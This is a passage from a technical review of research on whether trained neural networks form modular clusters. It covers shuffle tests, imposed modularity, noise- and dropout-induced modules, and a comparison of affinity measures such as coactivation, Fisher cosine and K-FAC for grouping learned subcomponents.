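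Absolute clusterability is the n-cut itself, while relative clusterability is how the n-cut compares with those of the shuffled copies. A network can have either without the other. The six-neuron network is clearly clusterable in the absolute sense, but each of its matrices has six distinct arrangements, which makes 36 equally likely shuffles. Six of these also have an n-cut of 0.4, so the network ties with one in six of its shuffles and fails the test. In two of those six, the best grouping puts both inputs with one hidden neuron and both outputs with the other, so a low n-cut does not guarantee that a group runs from input to output.

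Large networks tend to give the opposite result. With many thousands of weights, the random effects of each shuffle average out, so the shuffled copies have nearly identical n-cuts, and a trained network's n-cut can be lower than any of theirs by only a tiny margin.

### What Filan and colleagues found in 2020

The main experiments used perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The networks learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), or small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10, reduced to 28 by 28 grey pixels). After 20 rounds of ordinary training, Filan and colleagues trained the networks further while pruning the weights until 90 percent were zero. They chose pruning because pressure to minimise connections may also explain modularity in living things. For each dataset, they trained ten networks without dropout and ten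 with it. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. They then divided each network into four clusters.

| Dataset | Dropout | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Test accuracy | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 7 of 10 | 98.4% | 2.000 | 2.042 |
| MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 97.9% | 1.840 | 2.039 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 10 of 10 | 89.3% | 1.880 | 1.992 |
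| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 86.9% | 1.726 | 2.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 1 of 10 | 41.5% | 2.06 | 2.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9 of 10 | 42.2% | 1.840 | 1.997 |

Most networks passed, except those trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout, half of which were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. Results were similar with seven or ten clusters, but not with two. Dropout made networks more clusterable on every dataset. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to make each neuron spread its weight over many earlier neurons in case some dropped out. Dropout also lowered test accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and half a point on MNIST.

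The margins are small. On MNIST without dropout, an average of 50.0 percent of a cluster's link weight led outside it, compared with 51.1 percent in the shuffled copies. This gap of about one point was enough for seven of the ten networks to pass. Even in the most clusterable set, Fashion-MNIST with dropout, an average of 43 percent led outside. In untrained networks, the share ranged from about 58 to 61 percent. Filan and colleagues describe the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

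Part of the drop from the untrained level is not due to learning. Networks trained on random pixels with random labels failed to learn the data, but pruning still lowered their n-cut from 2.34 to 2.09. Their shuffled copies scored about the same (2.08). Pruning lowered the n-cut by making the graph sparser, since sparse graphs are easier to divide.

Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the non-zero weights, leaving the zeros in place, to see whether the location of the surviving connections explained the rest. These copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so the particular connections that pruning removed had helped separate the network into clusters. The representative unshuffled networks they plotted were more clusterable still, so the sizes of the surviving weights also contribute.

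The most informative control used only 3,000 random images, few enough for a network to memorise their labels. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised them, and all ten passed the shuffle test after pruning, with an average n-cut of 1.880, the same as on Fashion-MNIST. Before pruning, they were no more clusterable than untrained networks. Filan and colleagues conclude that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorisation and doesn't come automatically with training. Random labels contain no sub-tasks such as detecting sleeves or collars, so a network can pass the test without containing modules that anyone could interpret, and a low p-value isn't enough to show that the clusters perform distinct functions.

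### Do the clusters matter to the network?

Filan and colleagues followed up with lesions, setting the activations of chosen neurons to zero. They divided a Fashion-MNIST network into ten clusters and lesioned only the part of a cluster that lay in one hidden layer, because removing a whole cluster would have done severe damage in any case. They counted a part as important if it made up at least 5 percent of its layer and removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than removing any of 100 random sets of the same size. Some parts met this standard. Removing many others did significantly more damage than removing random sets but lowered accuracy by less than one point. Lesions of two parts at once suggested that parts of the same cluster in different layers pass information to each other, which is modest evidence that a cluster can work across layers. But the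 study covered one network, and Filan and colleagues close by warning that it offers "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

In 2021 the researchers replaced this study with two others. One confirmed that trained networks are often more clusterable than networks with the same distribution of weights, and introduced ways to promote clusterability with little loss of accuracy in multilayer perceptrons. The other, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), examined whether spectral clusters do distinct jobs. It measured a cluster's importance by lesioning it and its coherence by generating images that excite its neurons, and compared both results with those for random sets of neurons. It found evidence of local specialisation across a range of networks. This supports modules better than a low n-cut does because it concerns what the neurons do,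 but beating random sets does not show what job a cluster does or how cleanly it does it.

### Pre-trained models, and models trained to separate

Few networks in use are 90 percent zeros. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, examined ordinary trained networks, including language models, one weight matrix at a time. They divide a matrix's input neurons and output neurons into $k$ groups each, pair the groups up, and measure the share of squared weight that stays within the pairs:

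$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

With $k$ groups, a random grouping would score about $1/k$. A small image network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.6 with two groups, where chance is 0.5. The language model Pythia-70m also scored 0.60 with two groups, but it scored 0.24 with four (chance is 0.25) and 0.12 with eight (chance is 0.125). The researchers call the clusters "highly enmeshed".

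This comparison can overstate or understate clustering. An algorithm that searches for good groups should find ones slightly better than random even in a shuffled matrix. The published algorithm also runs k-means separately on the two sides of the matrix and has no step for deciding which input group belongs with which output group. Arbitrary pairing could therefore explain some of the scores at or below chance, so they are weaker evidence of enmeshment than they seem.

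Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to separate by adding a reward for $C$ to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

They assigned neurons arbitrarily to groups of equal size, since starting from better groups made no lasting difference. Separation was easy to produce. With four groups, two rounds of fine-tuning raised Pythia-70m's score from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 perfectly with every part fully separated. The researchers also measured how far each MLP matrix in GPT-2 small could be separated before performance began to fall. The paper concludes that separation didn't reduce overall performance, but in its own results, a version of Gemma trained to be modular did worse on chemistry questions than the ordinary version.

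Separating the clusters' connections was not enough to make them specialise in different functions, as Béna and Goodman also found with imposed modules. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but arbitrary groups of neurons in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, clusters hardly specialised in any type of chemistry question, with or without the extra training. The evidence for GPT-2 is unclear because the main text and an appendix interpret the same chart in opposite ways. According to one, most examples in the modular model depend on one or two clusters, while according to the other, three of the four clusters can each handle many examples alone.

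Separation did have one clear benefit, which was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues extracted a circuit for each CIFAR-10 class by removing every connection not needed to recognise that class. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 percent more parameters than those in the separated one. By the researchers' count, the connections between clusters make up only 0.37 percent of the network's parameters, so removing them can't directly explain the difference. Training seems to have reorganised the rest of the network as well.

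Splitting a layer into separate blocks also reduces its capacity to represent features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions available for features grows exponentially with a layer's width, so four separate blocks of 16 neurons have far fewer in total than one layer of 64. Golechha and colleagues present this as an advantage because sparse autoencoders would have less to search, but the lost capacity might contribute to Gemma's lower score.

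### Why noise and dropout produce modules

Golechha and colleagues had to impose their clusters, but Qian, Liang and Fiete (*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, 2025) found conditions under which clusters form on their own and match the structure of the task. Their networks had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and four outputs. Each output was a different random function of a single input, so a perfectly modular solution existed, with four separate channels. During training, they added noise to each neuron's activation $h$, with a variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$.

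With $\alpha = 0$, where the noise is the same size for every neuron, the networks learned the task but mixed the four channels. Four clusters appeared with $\alpha = 1$ or $2$, where the noise grows with a neuron's activity. Qian and colleagues detected the clusters from the eigenvalues of the Laplacian of a graph whose edges connect neurons with similar incoming weights. The number of eigenvalues close to zero gives the number of clusters, so the researcher doesn't have to choose $k$ beforehand.

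A network can give the right answer while mixing its channels, provided that the irrelevant contributions cancel. Noise spoils the cancellation. In a network with one hidden layer, the expected extra error is

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, |h_j|^{\alpha}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $W_{ij}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to output $i$. If $\alpha = 0$, the activations disappear from the formula and only a penalty on squared weights remains, which is the common technique of weight decay. This penalty doesn't change when the hidden channels mix, so it gives no reason to keep them apart. If $\alpha = 2$, each neuron's penalty is its squared activation times its squared outgoing weights. Using this product as a penalty, without any noise, also produced four clusters, provided that the neurons used a ReLU-like function. Functions that level off at high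 values gave weaker separation.

This account also offers an explanation for the dropout puzzle. Dropout sets a neuron's activation $h$ to zero with a fixed probability, so the variance of the disturbance is proportional to $h^2$, as in the case $\alpha = 2$. Qian and colleagues confirmed that dropout produced clusters in their networks. Lange and colleagues had also found that dropout sharply increased modularity, while penalties on the weights had smaller effects. Their graphs connected neurons that behave alike and ignored the weights between them. Because three such different measures agree, the effect of dropout is one of the firmer findings in this literature.

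Clusters can also merge and separate with depth. In one variant of the task, two of the four functions each took a blend of the same two inputs. The first layer had three clusters, one of which did the blending, and later layers had four. Clustering the whole network with a single value of $k$ would put the blending neurons in only one of the two channels, although they serve both.

Separation has drawbacks here too. Stronger noise gave clearer clusters but a higher test error. The amount of training data needed for clusters to form also grew exponentially with the number of independent functions, because the network has to learn from examples which inputs don't affect which outputs. Four independent functions are manageable, but a language model presumably has very many partly dependent ones, and these experiments don't show that the same penalty would separate them.

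### A test of whether a network can be decomposed at all

All of these methods start from the wiring. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, start from behaviour, and ask whether smaller parts can reproduce a classifier's decisions. They make one part per class by learning which of the frozen network's neurons or channels to keep. To decide on an input, they run every part and choose the class whose part gives the highest score. The network passes if it meets three conditions:

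- The parts together disagree with the original on at most 10 percent of difficult inputs, defined as the fifth of inputs where the original is least certain.
- No two parts overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of units in both parts divided by the number in either.
- Each part leaves out at least 30 percent of the network.

Only one of the four combinations of model and dataset passed. BERT-small, a compact language model, passed when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, with 5.2 percent disagreement and a maximum overlap of 0.36. It failed when sorting news articles into four categories, with 21 percent disagreement. Two image models failed on CIFAR-10. The abstract's claim that language transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries" under decomposition rests on one success and one failure.

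The overlap condition is also weaker than it looks. Each part kept half the units, and two halves chosen independently at random would share a quarter of all units and cover three quarters between them, for an overlap of one third. The largest overlap in the successful case was only slightly above that, so the parts are hardly more distinct than random halves. Lee and colleagues do show why a test needs both fidelity and separation. With an ordinary pruning method, disagreement with the original network was just 1 percent on difficult inputs, but the 14 parts overlapped by up to 0.99 and were practically the same network. Even so, parts that may share half their units are very different from clusters with few connections between them.

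### From neurons to learned units

These results provide little evidence either way about whether features or subcomponents form groups. In the toy network with 100 functions, for example, the neurons are enmeshed although the subcomponents fall into clean groups. In a transformer, one side of each MLP matrix is the residual stream, whose individual coordinates need not represent anything in particular. Pythia's low scores may therefore reflect the choice of coordinates as much as the computation. Golechha and colleagues also measured each matrix separately. They note that for a module to span several layers, the output groups of one matrix would have to match the input groups of the next, which their experiments did not require.

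The positive results don't transfer easily to a language model's features either. They come mainly from small networks with heavy pruning, dropout or specially designed noise, and features are a different kind of unit with different links.

The shuffle test can be adapted to learned units, but it needs a suitable null model. Permuting a whole weight matrix evens out the neurons' degrees, so a network with a few very strongly connected neurons may differ from its shuffles for that reason alone. The null model behind the modularity score $Q$ avoids this by preserving each node's total link weight. For learned units, it would make sense to shuffle the links rather than the model's weights, while keeping each unit's layer and total link weight fixed. Feature splitting could also mislead the test, because fragments of one feature form tight clusters that random shuffles would almost never reproduce.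 A graph full of such clusters could pass with a very low p-value even if it contained no mechanism that crosses layers.

Researchers who test for clusters should report, along with the p-value, the share of link weight that runs between groups, and check how many groups contain units from more than one layer. That share and the number of multi-layer groups both depend on what counts as a link in the graph. A weight matrix gives the links between neurons in adjacent layers, but the researcher has to choose how to define a link between two learned units in distant layers.

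## Deciding which units count as linked

A clustering algorithm groups units using a table of affinities, one number for each pair of units, so it can find only groups that are reflected in those numbers. In the most direct test so far, changing only the affinity measure took the result from an almost perfect match with the known mechanisms to no better than chance. The choice of measure matters this much because "linked" has several meanings, which can put the same units into different groups.

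### Three meanings of a link

Imagine a language model with four units. Unit A, in an early layer, is active when a text asks for the capital of France. Unit B, in a later layer, takes A's output and promotes the word "Paris". Unit C also promotes "Paris", but in sentences about the Eiffel Tower. Unit D promotes a question mark in quiz questions. If every quiz question in the dataset happens to ask about the capital of France, D is active on the same inputs as A and B, although it has no connection to either.

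| Affinity | What it joins | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | units used on the same inputs | {A, B, D}, {C} |
| Attribution | units that feed each other | {A, B}, {C}, {D} |
| Effect similarity | units that change the output in the same way | {A, B, C}, {D} |

In the last grouping, A belongs to the "Paris" cluster because it affects the output only through B. Someone who wants to know how the model answers the quiz question needs {A, B}, but to stop it from saying "Paris" they also need C. D is in the coactivation group only because it happens to be active alongside the group's other units in this dataset.

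### Coactivation and its corrections

The simplest affinity is a count. Bushnaq and colleagues round each subcomponent's causal importance $g$ to 0 or 1, with a default threshold of 0.01, and add up the text positions at which two subcomponents are both important:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{t} g_{t,i}\, g_{t,j}$$

Their description-length merging of subcomponents starts from this count. A continuous version skips the rounding and uses the causal importances as they are.

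Raw co-activation counts are biased towards units that are active often. The usual corrections need only the number of inputs on which each unit is active ($n_i$ and $n_j$), the number on which both are ($n_{ij}$), the number on which neither is ($n_{00}$), and the total $N$. The table shows the results for three pairs of units over 1,000 inputs. P and Q are each active on 100 inputs and share 80. R is active on 900 inputs and shares 90 with Q, exactly the number expected by chance. S and T are each active on two inputs and share one.

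| Measure | Formula | P and Q | Q and R | S and T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | $n_{ij}$ | 80 | 90 | 1 |
| Jaccard | $n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j-n_{ij})$ | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Dice | $2n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j)$ | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Overlap | $n_{ij}/\min(n_i,n_j)$ | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Simple matching | $(n_{ij}+n_{00})/N$ | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.998 |
| Phi | $\dfrac{N n_{ij}-n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i n_j (N-n_i)(N-n_j)}}$ | 0.78 | 0 | 0.50 |
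| Pointwise mutual information | $\log_2 \dfrac{N n_{ij}}{n_i n_j}$ | 3.0 | 0 | 8.0 |

The count and the overlap coefficient rank Q and R highest, though that pair overlaps only by chance. Simple matching counts two inactive units as agreeing, so it gives almost any two rare units a high score. Pointwise mutual information, which compares the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance, also ranks S and T first, because they were active together once. Phi, the Pearson correlation for values of 0 and 1, is zero when the overlap matches chance, and rare events inflate it less easily.

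*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used spectral clustering to compare all of these measures except the raw count and pointwise mutual information. The units were about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and two features counted as coactive if both occurred within the same block of 256 word-pieces. All five measures produced a cluster of features for code and mathematics. The phi clusters agreed best with clusters based on the directions of the features, far beyond chance. This favours phi, but similar directions are not evidence of a shared mechanism. Coactivation within 256 word-pieces also reflects shared topics more than steps of one computation.

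Correlation can also take into account the size of the activations. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) links two features in adjacent layers if their activations over the word-pieces of one prompt have a Pearson correlation above 0.9. Two features that are each active on only one word-piece, and on the same one, pass even this high threshold whatever they do, because their correlation is exactly 1. For very sparse features in a short prompt, the rule is therefore close to a test of whether they are active on the same word-piece. Deng and colleagues still found that removing or amplifying the resulting groups changed the model's answers in predictable ways.

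Correcting for frequency does not remove two weaknesses of coactivation. First, units may coactivate only because their inputs are correlated, as with unit D. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) notes that high co-occurrence often arises because one concept is strongly correlated with another, and phi would give A and D a perfect score. Second, related units may rarely coactivate. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families of features in which specific "children" are each active together with a general "parent" but rarely with one another. Feature splitting also produces related units that rarely coactivate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) tried to build a hierarchy from conditional coactivation, but one of its autoencoders produced too little of it to build any graph.

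### Weights and attribution

The strength of a link can be computed from the weights alone, so it doesn't depend on a dataset. For a subcomponent $i$ and a later one $j$ that communicate through the residual stream, it is the dot product $V_j^\top U_i$, as for transcoder features. But thousands of directions share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so many of these dot products are large by chance.

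Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear examples of accidental links in a one-layer transformer. They rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the word-piece "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. To separate such accidents from working links, they estimated how much each weight changes the output probabilities. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the smallest estimated effects raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss), and removing weights by size did much worse. Some large weights were sensible, such as those of a feature for Chinese text. A filter that needs less computation, used in earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reweights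 each virtual weight by how often the two units it connects are active together.

Attribution measures what passes along a connection on a particular input. Bushnaq and colleagues define the attribution from subcomponent $i$ to a later subcomponent $j$ as

$$\alpha_{i\to j} = \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i}\; a_i\; g_i$$

where $a$ is a subcomponent's activation. If the derivative is 0.5 and the source has an activation of 4, the attribution is 2 when the source is fully important and 0 when it isn't needed, even though its activation is still 4. To obtain one number for the whole dataset, they add up the attributions, divide by the source's total causal importance, and divide again by the typical size of the target's activation. Contributions of +2 on some inputs and −2 on others cancel in this sum, so they also compute a version that ignores the target's sign.

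Attribution would keep D out of the quiz mechanism, but it has limitations too. It describes the effect of a small change to a unit, which may differ from the effect of removing the unit entirely. Attribution is directed, while most clustering methods expect one symmetric number per pair. It also gives no direct link between units that work in parallel, such as the two subcomponents in different MLPs of the toy network that each compute part of the same ReLU function. Grouping such units requires comparing their attribution profiles, which are their full patterns of incoming and outgoing links.

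Affinities can also be combined. For subcomponents of an MLP's input matrix, Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied how much two subcomponents connect to the same neurons by how much they are important with large activations at the same time. They divided the product by each subcomponent's score with itself in turn, which gives each pair two scores. If two subcomponents have equal weights to the same neurons and are always active together, one at strength 10 and the other at strength 1, the score is 0.1 from the stronger one's side and 10 from the weaker one's. This asymmetry is deliberate because the stronger subcomponent largely determines what the neurons do. Most of the large scores were either between subcomponents already clustered together or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything. The agreement with the clusters is partly due to coactivation being used to compute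 both.

### Similarity of effect

Effect similarity compares what units do to the output, regardless of how the units are connected. Comparing their changes to the output scores directly can miss units that have the same effect. Suppose a model scores three possible next words. One unit raises the score of the first word by 1, and another lowers the scores of the other two by 1 each. As lists of changes, (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) have a dot product of zero and look unrelated. But both units change the probabilities in the same way, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

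The Fisher information matrix corrects for this. With respect to the output scores, it is $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ is the list of probabilities. For two lists of changes $u$ and $v$, the similarity on one input is

$$\cos_F(u,v) = \frac{u^\top F v}{\sqrt{(u^\top F u)(v^\top F v)}}$$

which is simply the correlation between the two lists, with each word weighted by its probability. In the example the numerator is 0.25 and so is each term under the root, so the similarity is 1.

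The same idea applies to weights. The Fisher matrix records how strongly changes to any two of a network's parameters together affect its predictions. As *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) explains, it uses labels drawn from those predictions instead of the true labels. A weight matrix with a million entries would have a Fisher matrix with a trillion, so researchers use an approximation called K-FAC. According to *The Geometry of Updates* (2026), K-FAC starts from the fact that the gradient for a weight matrix on one input is exactly the product of the matrix's input and the error signal passed back from the output. To simplify, it then treats inputs and error signals as roughly independent and ignores correlations between layers.

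The result needs only two small matrices per layer: $A$, the average product of the input activations with one another, and $G$, the same for the error signals. For two subcomponents of one weight matrix, it reduces to

$$k_{ij} = (V_i^\top A\, V_j)\,(U_i^\top G\, U_j)$$

The first factor in K-FAC is the average product of the two subcomponents' activations, which is a kind of coactivation. The second compares their effects on the output. Standard K-FAC assigns no link between different layers, so finding mechanisms that span layers requires adding the cross-layer terms.

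### The same neurons, different modules

Lange and colleagues tested whether such choices change the groups in practice. They trained 270 small networks to classify handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 percent accuracy. Within each layer they scored every pair of neurons in four ways:

- covariance, or how far the two neurons' activations rise and fall together across images;
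- input sensitivity, or how far the same pixels affect both neurons;
- output sensitivity, or how far both neurons affect the same outputs;
- the loss Hessian, or how far a change in one neuron alters the other's effect on the loss.

Covariance and input sensitivity are "upstream" measures, because they depend on what drives a neuron. The other two are "downstream" measures, which depend on what the neuron drives. For example,

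$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K} (h_{i,k}-\bar h_i)(h_{j,k}-\bar h_j)\right|, \qquad S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

where $h_{i,k}$ is neuron $i$'s activation on image $k$, $\bar h_i$ is its average, and $y_k$ is the list of outputs. With and without normalisation, this made eight affinities. For each one, the researchers searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score $Q$, and then compared the groupings using the similarity measure from *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017).

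The upstream measures usually agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Lange and colleagues had predicted that all the measures would give broadly consistent results. Training increased the agreement between the families only slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was also present in 500 untrained networks, so that part can't be evidence of learned modules.

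Digit classification may have no modular solution, and the study clustered each layer separately. It had no correct grouping for comparison, so it can't show which family of affinities is better. It does show that reasonable affinities can find different modules.

### Scoring a grouping against the truth

Where the true groups are known, the usual score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It looks at every pair of units and asks whether the two groupings agree on putting them together. Let $o_{ij}$ be the number of units that true group $i$ shares with recovered group $j$, and let $o_{i\cdot}$ and $o_{\cdot j}$ be the sizes of those groups. In the form given in *Clustering Future Scenarios Based on Predicted Range Maps* (2021),

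$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{o_{ij}}{2} - E}{\frac12\left[\sum_i\binom{o_{i\cdot}}{2}+\sum_j\binom{o_{\cdot j}}{2}\right]-E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{o_{i\cdot}}{2}\,\sum_j\binom{o_{\cdot j}}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Here $\binom{o}{2}$ is the number of pairs among $o$ units, $n$ is the total number of units, and $E$ is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. Suppose the true groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and an algorithm returns {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Four pairs are together in both groupings. The true groups contain six pairs and the returned groups contain seven, so $E = 6 \times 7 / 15 = 2.8$, and the ARI is $(4-2.8)/(6.5-2.8)$, or 0.32. The unadjusted Rand index, which is the share of all pairs on which the groupings agree, is higher, at 0.67, because it does not correct for chance.

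The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. It is negative when two groupings agree less than expected by chance. The chance level assumes that units are shuffled among groups while the number and sizes of the groups stay fixed. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) shows that a different random model can change how groupings rank, so small differences in ARI deserve little weight.

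### Ten affinities on networks with known mechanisms

*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, by William Mayner for the interpretability company Goodfire, compares ten affinities on 20 published decompositions of toy networks like the one with 100 ReLU functions. Fifteen were made with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, five each for networks of one, two and three layers. The other five were made with VPD, all for two-layer networks. Mayner derived the correct groups from the networks' parameters, counting subcomponents in different layers as one mechanism if they serve the same function.

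Mayner registered the plan in advance, naming Fisher cosine as the primary method and predicting that it would beat coactivation and at least match K-FAC. Because beating a broken baseline would mean little, coactivation would count as functioning only if its pair-discrimination AUC was at least 0.60. This AUC is the probability that a random pair from the same mechanism has a higher affinity than a random pair from different mechanisms, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

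| Affinity | Mean ARI | Pair AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous coactivation | 0.9923 | 0.9965 |
| Binary coactivation, threshold 0.1 | 0.9758 | 0.9972 |
| Binary coactivation, threshold 0.01 | 0.7610 | 0.9824 |
| Full K-FAC | 0.2479 | 0.9417 |
| Tangent-field (gradient-based) | 0.2109 | 0.8701 |
| Conditional Fisher | 0.0960 | 0.6580 |
| Shuffled control | −0.0009 | 0.5006 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.0119 | 0.4215 |
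| Hellinger | −0.0142 | 0.7112 |
| Identity-G (control that ignores direction) | −0.0213 | 0.4493 |

These scores use the correct number of clusters. Fisher cosine scored worse than continuous coactivation on every network, with a gap of 1.0042 (95 percent interval 0.9851 to 1.0158). With other numbers of clusters, coactivation still scored better in 99.6 percent of comparisons. Fisher cosine's AUC was 0.42, meaning that pairs from the same mechanism tended to have slightly lower affinities than other pairs. A different clustering algorithm probably wouldn't help, because the information was already missing from the affinities.

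This failure is surprising, because the subcomponents that compute one function should all change the same output. The functions may share neurons, so that a small change to any subcomponent affects many outputs and makes the comparison less clear. K-FAC may do better because of its coactivation factor. Its average combines two very different scores, 0.800 on the VPD networks and only about 0.06 on the SPD ones.

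K-FAC has an AUC of 0.94 but an ARI of only 0.25 because true links are rare. In the toy network with two MLPs and 100 functions, the input matrices contain 200 subcomponents, which form 100 correct pairs and 19,800 incorrect ones. At an AUC of 0.94, a correct pair still ranks below more than a thousand incorrect ones on average, so an affinity used for clustering needs an AUC very close to 1.

The threshold matters too. Rounding at 0.01, the default in Bushnaq and colleagues' merging method, gave a mean ARI of 0.76, compared with 0.98 at 0.1. The uncertainty around that drop is wide, but keeping the continuous values avoids having to choose a threshold.

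Coactivation probably works better on the toy task than it would on natural text. The toy inputs are nearly always zero and vary independently, so two subcomponents are regularly needed together only if they serve the same function. In natural text, grammar, topic and format vary together. The five one-layer networks also can't test linking across layers, though the networks with several layers gave almost the same result: 1.000 for two-layer SPD, 0.999 for three-layer SPD and 0.970 for VPD. The VPD figure covers only the input matrices, because all ten output matrices failed a quality check.

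### A benchmark where coactivation fails

The order was reversed on another benchmark, for which Mayner built 27 decompositions with planted groups, each with 64 learned components. Fisher cosine reached a mean ARI of 0.3605 and K-FAC 0.3140, while binary and continuous coactivation scored −0.0007 and −0.0018. Binary coactivation failed the baseline check with an AUC of 0.47, so Mayner treats the result as a test of the instrument rather than as evidence that Fisher cosine is better.

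That reading of the registered rules is fair, but the benchmark still matters for choosing an affinity. Coactivation can lack usable information about the groups, and nobody can check for this on a real language model because the check requires knowing the correct groups.

Another set of constructed cases tested the weakness of effect similarity separately. When two mechanisms had independent triggers but the same effect on the output, like B and C in the "Paris" example, binary coactivation scored 0.484 higher than Fisher cosine. When the triggers had a correlation of 0.5, the difference fell to 0.221. Over all the constructed cases, Fisher cosine scored 0.161 higher on average, but the interval from −0.026 to 0.336 includes zero, so neither affinity was clearly better.

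### The 67-million-parameter model

Mayner then turned to the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed with VPD. Nobody knows its true mechanisms, so the comparison had to rely on what happens when clusters are switched on and off. The original plan required that no document contribute text to both the clustering and the test, but this was impossible because the stored training text had no document labels. Before computing any test results, Mayner amended the protocol to split the data by sequence instead. Passages from one document may therefore have ended up in both the clustering and test data, although this would affect every method.

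The main measure, compression, adds up the damage to the model's next-word predictions over masking levels common to all the methods, so lower is better. On the validation data, 1,024 clusters did better than 512, 2,048 or 4,096. On 196 unseen sequences in each of four runs, tangent-field clusters scored 0.0129 worse than those from continuous coactivation, Fisher cosine clusters 0.0113 worse and K-FAC clusters 0.0109 worse. Coactivation, tangent-field and K-FAC averaged 0.0080 on the validation data, which suggests that coactivation did almost no damage.

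The control that ignores direction came second, 0.0070 behind coactivation and ahead of all three gradient-based methods. Information about the direction of effects evidently didn't help here. The shuffled control produced no comparable number, so none of these scores can be compared with chance.

Mayner also tested two behaviours, closing brackets and choosing the right possessive pronoun. Necessity is the fall in the log-probability of the correct word when the selected clusters are removed. Recovery is the share of the model's performance that returns when only those clusters are switched on. Coactivation scored best on both measures for both behaviours, leading by 7 to 8 nats in necessity. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the coactivation clusters lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.24 nats, and those clusters alone restored 99.9 percent of the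 model's performance. Removing the K-FAC clusters lowered it by 1.78 nats, and those clusters alone restored 0.1 percent of the performance.

Those figures may reflect general damage to the model rather than the loss of one skill, since a fall of 14.24 nats leaves "her" with a probability below one in a million. Off-target disruption, the damage that removing the clusters does to predictions on unrelated text, also suggests this, because it was lower for tangent-field and K-FAC than for coactivation. On the bracket prompts, tangent-field's was 6.18 nats lower. Mayner judged that the losses in necessity and recovery outweighed this advantage.

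Cluster size could also explain these results. If coactivation grouped many frequently used subcomponents into a few very large clusters, removing one would damage nearly everything and keeping it would restore nearly everything. The results for necessity, recovery and off-target disruption would then be the same whether or not the clusters were mechanisms. Comparing clusters of equal size would show whether size explains the results. The plan included a stricter causal test of how clusters interact, which needed 256 exactly matched pairs in each comparison. The coactivation clusters produced no such pairs in any run, so Mayner could not do the test.

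### Choosing an affinity

For weight subcomponents, continuous coactivation is the best-supported choice, and little evidence supports Fisher cosine outside constructed cases. This doesn't necessarily hold for transcoder or autoencoder features, because Mayner's coactivation uses causal importance, which already includes some downstream information. A feature's activation shows only that the feature is present. Two features can be active on all the same inputs while one of them has no effect on the output.

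Attribution provides a second check on groups found by coactivation. If the units in a group coactivate strongly but have hardly any attribution between them, they may be working in parallel, or they may be unrelated, like D and the "Paris" units. New data can often distinguish these cases. For example, a few quiz questions about Japan would activate D without A or B.

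## Finding groups with community detection

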